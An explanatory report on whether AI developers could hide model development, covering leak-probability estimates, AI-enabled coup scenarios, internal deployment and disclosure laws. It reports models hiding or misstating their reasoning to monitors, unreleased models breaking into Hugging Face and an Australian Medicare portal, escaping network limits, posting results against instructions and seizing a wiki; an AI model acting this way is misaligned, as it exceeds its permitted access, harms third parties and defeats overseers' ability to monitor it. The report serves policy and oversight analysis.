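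The most serious doubts concern the three scandals. In the discussion that nmrqip started, Martin Robbins objected that one value of p was more than 50 times the others, so so few cases could not support a general figure. The journal's editor, Chris Bauch, replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This answers Robbins only in part, because the lowest estimate from three exposed cases may still be too high for secrets in general. If nine other programmes like PRISM had each run for six years without a leak, the estimate would fall roughly tenfold. Grimes accepts that using exposed cases may bias the result, but thinks his other cautious choices more than offset this.

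One of those choices was to count everyone at the NSA as knowing about PRISM, although he says the real number was probably much lower. If only 3,000 people knew, p would be about 41 in a million, and a secret kept by 1,000 people would have an 18 per cent chance of exposure over five years instead of 2 per cent. The two errors therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

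The start date of the Tuskegee secret is also disputed. Grimes uses 1947, when penicillin was available and the doctors withheld it. Hagen argues that the deception began with the study in 1932 and so lasted 40 years. Using 40 years lowers Tuskegee's p, the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, to 2.6 in a million, which is below Grimes's supposed minimum. It also lowers the chance that a secret kept by 30,000 people is exposed within five years from 44 per cent to 31 per cent.

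Hagen goes further and calls the Tuskegee case a simple proof that the analysis fails, because if thousands of people kept that secret for 40 years, others could too. This argument counts against the claim that large conspiracies soon collapse, but not against the formula, which predicts that about a third of such secrets would survive for 40 years when given Grimes's own figures for Tuskegee. The case is also an odd example of secrecy, because the researchers published their results in medical journals while deceiving the men they were studying.

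Biopreparat is a harder test for the formula. If the Soviet programme had 65,000 staff, the highest estimate, even the lowest p gives an even chance of exposure within three years and a 96 per cent chance within 14. The first senior defector came forward after about 14 years. The most likely explanation is that far fewer than 65,000 people understood the programme, and that those who did lived in a police state with no independent press. The formula can account for these facts only through guesses at N and p.

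Its percentages are therefore too uncertain to use in deciding how much inspection a project needs. They also leave out discovery by outsiders, such as the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of people who know affects the chance of exposure. While that chance is small, it is roughly p × N × t, so halving the number of people has about the same effect as halving the time. Ryan Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that arguments of this kind cannot rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. Grimes thinks that secrets last mainly because few people know them.

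### If AI systems replaced most of the insiders

Large technical projects have needed many people, any of whom might expose the project or refuse to take part. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. Their main concern is a small group seizing political power, but part of the argument applies to any hidden project. If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, a company's leaders could replace most of their staff with systems trained to obey them. The leaders could then develop more capable models without involving anyone else, and conceal how capable those models were.

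Davidson and colleagues were reasoning in April 2025 about systems much more capable than those that existed then, not reporting something that had happened. The effect of a smaller staff on secrecy depends heavily on how readily people leak. If they leak as readily as at the FBI laboratory, cutting a project's staff from 1,000 to 50 reduces the five-year chance of exposure from 66 per cent to 6 per cent. At PRISM's leak rate, the same cut reduces it from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which makes little practical difference because human insiders were already unlikely to expose the project.

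The remaining staff might also be less willing to talk, since each of five people who share a secret knows that a leak would be easy to trace. But the people who were replaced could still talk, and former employees exposed Theranos. Grimes expects that removing members of a conspiracy quickly would cause panic and division, making a leak more likely. A company might avoid this problem by automating its research gradually, before starting anything it needed to hide, since the people who left would have nothing to reveal.

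AI systems might also report wrongdoing, but *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) points out that, unlike with human employees, the organisation that produces an AI system can monitor its internal operation and modify it. A manager can threaten an engineer but cannot directly change the engineer's values. An AI system's willingness to report its producer therefore offers little protection if the producer can remove that willingness unnoticed. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get round a project's security. They also want security measures that hold even against senior executives, which would make such refusals harder to remove.

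Records may offer better protection. People who plan something in a corridor may leave no trace, but AI systems given the same work usually receive written instructions and produce written output, which a company can store. Davidson and colleagues recommend logging the use of AI inside companies and reviewing the logs for signs of tampering. They also want developers to share information about how they use compute. An auditor could learn much more from a complete set of logs than from interviewing staff who each knew only their own task.

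AI systems can also pass on confidential information by accident. *PRISM* (2026), a paper unrelated to the NSA programme, studies chains of AI agents in which each agent can read what earlier ones have written. If each later agent has a probability of at least δ of repeating a secret, the chance of a leak somewhere among m later agents is at least 1 − (1 − δ)^m. When δ is 1 per cent, this minimum is about 10 per cent for ten agents and 63 per cent for 100. In experiments with chains of one to four agents, longer chains leaked more often.

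This resembles Grimes's formula with AI agents in place of people, except that a secret leaked in an agent's output may reach only the managers who already know it. The paper also presents a method for detecting and reducing such leaks, so a careful organisation might prevent many of them. The paper's results support the idea that AI systems scatter information through a company's files, where an overseer would still have to find it.

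Records have exposed some hidden programmes, but they can also be lost or destroyed. Inspectors seized documents in Baghdad that forced Iraq to admit to weapons research. However, the Brazilian nuclear commission's sensitive papers disappeared before its new president arrived, and Volkswagen supervisors told engineers to destroy a document about the software. Logs are likely to help most when someone outside the project has a right to read them and the project's leaders cannot alter them. A project that kept its AI systems out of the company's ordinary records would escape this check unless an overseer could tell that some computation was missing from those records.

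Hidden AI research may leave less physical evidence than weapons programmes did. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. The paper therefore gives human sources a large role, including whistleblowers and interviews with researchers and people close to them. It also suggests looking for signs in hiring and chip rentals. Even a weak signal could justify a closer look, much as the electricity supply at Tarmiya did in Iraq.

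Other proposals are meant to make each remaining insider more likely to speak. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) argues that a whistleblower programme could make many other AI rules more effective by uncovering breaches of them. Its evidence has the same gap as the table of exposures, because a study of whistleblowers cannot include the employees who kept quiet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that some people working on a secret training run would come forward because they fear what they are building. That is plausible for researchers who already worry about the technology, but a project's leaders could choose staff who don't.

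*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes an arrangement in which a developer would periodically send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier, the body checking the agreement, where they could report a violation. Because the visits would be routine, they would not identify anyone as a whistleblower. Limits on what employees could disclose would protect trade secrets. If the developer left people out or sent impostors, others in the group could report that too.

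Such visits would work best in a company where many people know what is going on. If only five people knew about a hidden run, the developer might leave out all five, and the employees who attended might not notice their absence. If the number of insiders were cut from 1,000 to 50, each remaining person would have to be about 20 times as likely to speak to keep the chance of disclosure roughly the same.

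## How much AI development happens out of outsiders' sight?

A company can keep an AI model from outsiders without breaking any rule. An unreleased model is one the public cannot use, but its developer may have announced it. An undisclosed model is one whose existence the developer has not made public. Developing a model becomes an undisclosed parallel programme only when the developer hides the work from an overseer it has a duty to tell.

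Unreleased models are routine, because every model spends some time inside the company first. Undisclosed models are harder to document, and the evidence usually comes later, from the developer. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in a conference talk on 5 August 2026 that it had begun training two unreleased models on 7 May and 11 June, 90 and 55 days earlier. Such a delay leaves outsiders unaware of a model for months, but is not in itself a breach of duty.

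None of the events described below has been shown to involve a developer hiding a model that it had a duty to report. To prove such a case, an investigator would have to show that the duty covered that model and that the developer withheld or falsified what it had to report, as Volkswagen admitted doing with its engines. The lack of a proven case is weak reassurance, because a successfully hidden model would not be known to outsiders.

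### Apollo Research's argument

In April 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that companies would keep more of their most advanced models for internal use, in some cases permanently. It based this mainly on money and competition. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers. If models could do their jobs, a company might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and their work could be worth far more than the income from selling access to the models. Selling access would also let competitors use them.

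AI companies wait before releasing some models, but there was little evidence that the waits were growing, as Stix and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and finished a speech tool called Voice Engine more than a year before making it public. An employee of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out six months later.

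Stix and colleagues also expected internal models to be more dangerous than released ones. Researchers often work with versions that never refuse a request. A model that helps with research may need access to the company's code, computers and unpublished methods, which no customer's copy would have. Companies have less commercial reason to fix a fault that only their own staff will see.

The paper describes two ways this could go badly. In the first, a company uses its models to build better models, which then do more of the work on the next generation. Progress could become too fast for governments to prepare for or for the company's own staff to check. The danger would be greater if a model were scheming, meaning that it covertly pursued goals its developers had not intended, because it would be helping to build its own successors. In the second, the models follow instructions, but the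 few people with access to them gain enough economic and political power to overthrow a government.

Stix and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use and test models for scheming before staff start using them.
- Written rules should limit who can use the most advanced models, and for what.
- One body should decide on internal deployment, and a separate technical team should monitor it.
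- Companies should share test results and safety plans with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies.
- Companies and governments should agree emergency plans in advance.

Regulators already place similar controls on dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides before anything goes on sale. The plan's weakness is that it relies on companies to act voluntarily. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy supplies and better security in return for openness, which might persuade a company that is merely reluctant to share information, but not one with something to hide.

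### How the argument has held up

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), in which more than two dozen sources said that the companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release them safely. Some models had hidden their reasoning in tests, or had written a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use and whether to train new ones at all. These debates did not mean that either company had formally decided to stop development or public releases, as *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (unwire.hk, 2026) pointed out.

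The sources are anonymous, and Mills does not measure the gap between released and unreleased models. However, some of the supporting evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce hundreds of other proofs.

In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied having much stronger models in-house. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. On 18 November OpenAI had also given the dates of a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models. According to unwire.hk, the pause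 ran from 20 September to 1 October and followed an internal model's escape from its network restrictions.

The Axios report supports Apollo's prediction that the strongest models would be inside the companies, but suggests a different motive. Stix and colleagues expected companies to hold models back to stay ahead of competitors. The people Mills spoke to wanted to hold them back because nobody could reliably control them, and some feared that executives would release them anyway for profit. The motive matters for oversight because a company that withholds a model for safety has little reason to keep it from a regulator, while one trying to stay ahead of competitors has more.

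Democratic politicians reacted to the report by calling for closer oversight. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

AI companies also say that their models now do much of the work of building AI. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of its code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. That is a large share, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Writing code is only part of research, and readers cannot tell from the figure who chose the experiments or judged the results.

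OpenAI said that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it may still be small. Outsiders cannot independently check either company's figure.

The evidence is stronger for Apollo's warning about weaker safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. An "internal-only research model" carried out much of the activity. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it concluded in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe.

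No public evidence shows that anyone has used an internal model to seize power. The reported cases of hidden reasoning resemble scheming, but they do not establish that any model was pursuing a lasting goal of its own rather than trying to score well on its current task.

### How long the 2026 incidents took to come out

The Hugging Face attack was one of several cases in 2026 in which models under development reached computers outside the company. In a smaller incident, also listed in the table, an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

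| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or authorities knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI: GitHub posts | By about 11 May | – | – | 20 July |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Weeks before the press report, according to staff | – | By 7 September |
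| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | – | – | By late September |

A dash in the comparison marks a missing date, so only the Hugging Face and Medicare rows show every step. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure about badly configured security tests. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* describes the Google case, in which a Gemini model entered the companies' systems during a similar test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems before release.

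Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's own monitoring detected the intrusion and that it reported the attack to law enforcement. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites sources who said that OpenAI did not notice for a week. According to Willison, OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. In late July it was still unclear whether OpenAI had told the federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment when The National (2026) asked.

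OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. The behaviour that led to the attack had appeared in its research systems more than two months before, according to CyberScoop, and OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", Axios reports. This looks more like structural secrecy than a decision to hide anything, and OpenAI's plan to centralise its incident handling fits that reading.

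The Medicare case took much longer to become public. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which it did not intend to release, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model got into non-public parts of a statistics service run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen anyone's medical records.

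The government learned of the breach 84 days later, on the dates given by the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which uses documents the government gave to parliament, puts the access early on 19 June in Canberra time, making the delay 83 days. The 18 June date is probably the American one. On the Canberra dates, it took 97 days for the news to reach the public:

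- **54 days:** OpenAI did not know, or at least had not recorded the breach. It found the activity during a review of "billions" of past training and evaluation runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack.
- **29 days:** OpenAI knew but did not tell the government. It wanted to finish investigating first, and later said it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).
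- **14 days:** The government had OpenAI's email but had not told the public. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next afternoon. It took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office.

Australia's own systems had not detected the breach either, and Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

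The first notice also seems to have been wrong about credentials (passwords or access keys). In its email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to them, but in a statement at the end of the month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but an official who relied on the email would have underestimated the breach. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the access and the company's response.

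### What the delays reveal about hidden training

An overseer who relies on a developer's reports can learn of a problem only after the developer does. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 29 to report it. A law requiring immediate notification could have removed only the 29-day delay. To shorten the first 54 days, someone would have had to search the company's records sooner. An outside auditor with access to the same records might still have missed one breach among billions of runs.

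The reporting delays are evidence of poor monitoring and slow notification, but they do not show that anyone hid a training run from an overseer entitled to know about it. OpenAI openly says that it trains and tests unreleased models, and the Medicare breach happened during that work. OpenAI then emailed the Australian government about the breach, which the government had not noticed. A company trying to hide the model would have had good reason not to do so. Transformer reported one legal analyst's view that even the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for reporting under state AI laws.

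The delays also do not show how quickly a concealed run would become known. These incidents became public partly because the models accessed other people's computers. Hugging Face could detect an intruder in its own systems, but not a model that stayed inside OpenAI and behaved well. The table therefore probably overstates how visible AI companies are.

The German wiki incident is harder to explain as slowness. A group of OpenAI's agents took over the site, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had put pressure on staff, but as Fortune describes it, that denial does not cover the complaint about executives. If the employees are right, OpenAI deliberately kept an incident from the public. That would still not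 be a hidden training programme, and it would breach a duty only if OpenAI was required to report the incident.

### What boards and safety reviewers were told

Disputes about who knew what also arise inside AI companies. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast that the board was not told in advance about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from Twitter. Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, replied in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he disagreed with her recollection of events. The directors' reply may explain why managers thought the launch too minor to mention, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that the board was not told.

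The other dispute concerns a board that OpenAI and Microsoft set up to review the safety of new models before release. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft at first said the tests had not used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some small tests had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed those tests beforehand.

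Microsoft's test comes closer to an undisclosed parallel programme than the ChatGPT launch does. The safety board existed to approve such uses in advance, and the test ran inside a product that was already public. Like the privacy reviewers on Google's Dragonfly project, the board's members could not assess work they had not heard about. But the test was small, and the public accounts do not establish whether anyone meant to bypass the board or just failed to consult it. Microsoft's mistaken first answer suggests that even its spokespeople did not know what the company had tested.

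After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave its internal overseers a more visible role. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its board's Safety and Security Committee would oversee the review, and later that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how the models had behaved. They could examine evidence that the public had not seen. But OpenAI chose the outside groups and brought them in only after the attack. Their work could explain what had gone wrong, but it gave no one a standing right to look for further problems.

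## What must AI developers disclose, and where do the duties stop?

OpenAI chose which outsiders could examine the Hugging Face attack. The EU AI Act and newer laws in California, New York and Illinois now give governments some say in what the largest AI developers must reveal. All four laws use the amount of computation behind a model to determine whether it is covered, and rely mainly on developers to report their own models.

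California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act has applied since 1 January 2026 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, SB 315 is the first state AI law to require independent audits.

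The three states use nearly identical definitions. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant to hidden work apply only to large developers.

| Law | What triggers the duty | When it falls due | Does it reach models used only internally? | Who else checks | Maximum penalty |
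|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing the model will reach it | Disputed | The European Commission and experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Report at or before release; internal-risk summary every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Yes, through the summaries | State officials review incident reports | $1 million per violation |
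| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; company disclosure statement every two years | Yes, through the summaries | A new state office reviews incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in New York, but a yearly disclosure statement, and a yearly audit from 2028 | Yes, through the summaries and the audit | An auditor the developer hires; state officials | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

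A company with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million under the European rules, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. The states can penalise several violations separately. Their main penalty clauses cover only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but these clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

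### What a compute threshold measures

The thresholds are based on the number of operations used to build a model. The cluster of 30,000 H100s described earlier would pass the European threshold after nine and a half days and the American one after 95 days.

The state laws count all the computing used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good results). If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP on the original training run and 3 × 10^25 on later training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. The laws cover that model, although neither stage would have met the threshold alone.

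Legislators like this measure because developers know the figure early. Developers have to reserve chips before training, when they can't yet be sure what the model will be able to do. *Recital 112*, part of the EU act's explanatory text as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer's two weeks to notify the Commission start when a model reaches the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or when "it becomes known" that it will. A developer that waited for the 30,000-chip cluster to pass the threshold could notify the Commission as late as day 23 or 24, about a quarter of the way through a run of 10^26 FLOP. But a developer planning a run of that size knows before training starts that the model will cross the threshold, so its two weeks should begin earlier.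 Under the state laws, starting a large enough run makes a company a frontier developer, but the company does not have to tell the state that the run has begun.

Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Better methods let developers get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold can miss capable models while catching more and more ordinary ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. With that many models, a regulator may have to review a sample of the reports instead of reading them all.

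The figure is also hard for anyone but the developer to check. California's legislature seems to have seen this problem, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model is covered.

### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in California and uses it only to help its own researchers. Under SB 53, it must publish a safety framework that includes how it manages the risk of catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

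The company need not publish a report on the model itself until it "deploys" the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party. No provision requires the company to give the state a list of its models or training runs. If its revenue were $400 million, it would not owe the framework or the summaries either, however much compute it had used. That could matter for a well-funded company that has not begun to sell anything.

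The summaries may reveal little, because the company writes them about its own assessments, using thresholds it has chosen. It can also propose a different reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois it needs the state's agreement, but in California it only has to announce the schedule. All three laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. California also limits them to officials with a specific need to know. New York expressly lets its office share them with other parts of government, which reduces the risk that only people without the expertise to judge a worrying summary will read it.

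New York's law also applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a model that a company trained and used entirely elsewhere would fall outside it. Crowell & Moring read the three laws as reaching practically every major developer in the world, because their products are available to users in those states. That is probably right about the companies, but it is less clear whether the laws cover a model with no outside users.

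### The argument over the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research says it is an open question whether the act covers such deployment, but argues that it covers most internal use.

Pistillo starts with the act's definitions. The act applies to companies "putting into service" AI systems in the EU, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union", so a developer that gives its own European staff access to a system seems to qualify. He also points to provisions on organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and on systems whose output is used there. These might cover a European office, or an American office whose model produces work for Europe.

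The act's heaviest duties apply to models, which are trained programs, rather than to systems, which connect a model to whatever lets people use it. For general-purpose models, the act's opening provision refers only to "placing on the market", so a company could argue that a model it never sells is exempt. Apollo Research finds this argument unpersuasive. A company's staff rarely use a model on its own. They connect it to tools and give it permissions, which makes it part of a system, and the act's explanatory text treats a model as placed on the market once its developer puts such a system into service.

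That text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*. It exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, provided they do not affect people's rights. But it says that models with "systemic risk", the act's term for those above the threshold or otherwise judged capable of serious harm, should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the same limit.

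This is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, but it may not settle a court case, because recitals help judges interpret an EU law but cannot create a duty that its articles do not contain. A company could also rely on the exclusions for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that never markets a model might claim indefinitely that it is still prototyping.

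Pistillo draws the line at the moment staff start using the model. Testing before that point would be exempt, while internal use after it would be covered unless the company had built and deployed the system solely for scientific research. A model that also helped the legal department or wrote code for a product would be covered. A model built only to do AI research is the hard case, because it fits the exemption best, but the use of AI to build more capable AI is one of the main reasons people worry about internal deployment.

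The EU's voluntary code of practice covers such uses more directly. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the act. According to Pistillo, signatories must report how a model has been used, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and describe in general terms how they intend to develop it over the next six months. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. These disclosures are useful, but a developer may not make them for an internal model it believes the act does not cover.

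### Why self-reporting tests correctness better than completeness

A regulator who receives a report can check it against the developer's published framework, ask for the supporting records or wait for an employee to contradict it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must also keep the full text of any redacted material for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

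These rules make it risky to submit a false report about a known model. They do much less to reveal a model missing from the reports, just as sampling declared nuclear material cannot reveal an undeclared stock. Leaving out a model can be illegal. A large developer breaks the law in all three states if it assesses the risk of using the model internally and does not send the summary. But a state would have to suspect that the assessment existed before it could enforce the law.

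New York and Illinois require large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must give the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but it does not have to list the company's models. New York's office can write further reporting rules, and could probably use this power to ask for a confidential list of large training runs.

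The developer would still compile such a list, but an omission would be easier to prove. At present a company might say that it had not formally assessed an internal model, or had thought the model too minor to mention. If the law required developers to list every run above the threshold, leaving one out would be a clear breach.

The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the developer never reported it, and an official panel of scientists can alert the Commission to such models. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it has classified as posing systemic risk, so researchers and competitors can notice if a well-known product is missing. These measures are of little help when nobody outside the company knows the model exists.

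### What auditors and inspectors may see

The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes further than the other state laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks, reports and internal-risk summaries, and must have access to people with technical expertise in AI safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

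The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the job, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must describe any material departure from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer can still redact it for reasons such as trade secrets or security.

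The developer may also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. This is reasonable when the documents describe how to steal a model, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare this year's account with last year's. Pentagon cost analysts on the A-12 faced a milder version of this rule.

An Illinois auditor could be the first outsider with a legal right to check whether a company has left an internal model out of its assessments. To do this properly, the auditor could reasonably ask for a list of every frontier model in use, and perhaps for records of how the company used its chips. The act does not expressly require the auditor to ask for either. The company chooses its auditor each year, so an auditor that wants to be hired again may ask for less.

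California legislators have also approached the problem by proposing rules for auditors. SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety practices, with some protection against lawsuits for developers that passed. This would give developers a reason to invite scrutiny, though certifiers might be lenient to win customers. AB 1405, from the same session, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would take complaints about their conduct. This could help remove bad auditors but would not by itself give good ones any access.

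The European Commission's powers are much stronger. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an evaluation to include access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computers that host it. The Commission can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were looking at, which would make it harder for the developer to prepare for their questions.

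The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This is stricter than the Illinois rule. It could leave few candidates, because many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that make them.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market. A threat to sales helped change Volkswagen's behaviour, but such a threat is weaker when a company never planned to sell the model. For internal models, a regulator has to rely more on fines, or on harm to the company's reputation and other products.

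### Exemptions for research and national security

New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, which provides computing to researchers. California and Illinois have no such general exemption. But in all three states, giving outsiders access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so the developer need not publish a report first. This seems sensible, since otherwise a company would have a reason not to let independent researchers test an unreleased model.

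The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems placed on the market for military, defence or national security purposes, according to Bird & Bird's *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide*. The exclusion covers systems used exclusively for those purposes, so selling a general product to an army would not exempt the version everyone else uses.

Several smaller provisions in the state laws deal with national security. The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk exclude lawful activity by the federal government, and developers may redact published documents to protect national security. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company that built a model under a secret contract might therefore be neither able nor required to tell California about it. Any oversight would then depend on whether federal officials or Congress had been properly informed,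 as it did with the Manhattan Project and the President's Surveillance Program.

### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

The federal government has its own review of powerful models, but participation is voluntary. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to design a framework for examining certain models before they reach the public. Crowell & Moring note that the order set no compute threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

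Officials finished the framework by an internal deadline of 1 August, and the White House showed it to selected technology companies that month. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that smaller companies and those that publish their models for anyone to use were mostly left out. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework.

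The government may be right to keep some parts of such a framework secret, such as the exact tests it uses to see whether a model can help build a weapon. Hiding the list of what companies must submit and when is harder to defend, because without it smaller developers cannot prepare and outsiders cannot tell whether a company has left something out. A review before public release also may not cover models that stay inside a company. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also address risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

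On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor who reported to such a committee could tell directors what managers had not, which might have helped OpenAI's board in 2022. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and a company that broke it would not face the fines it could face for breaking the state laws.

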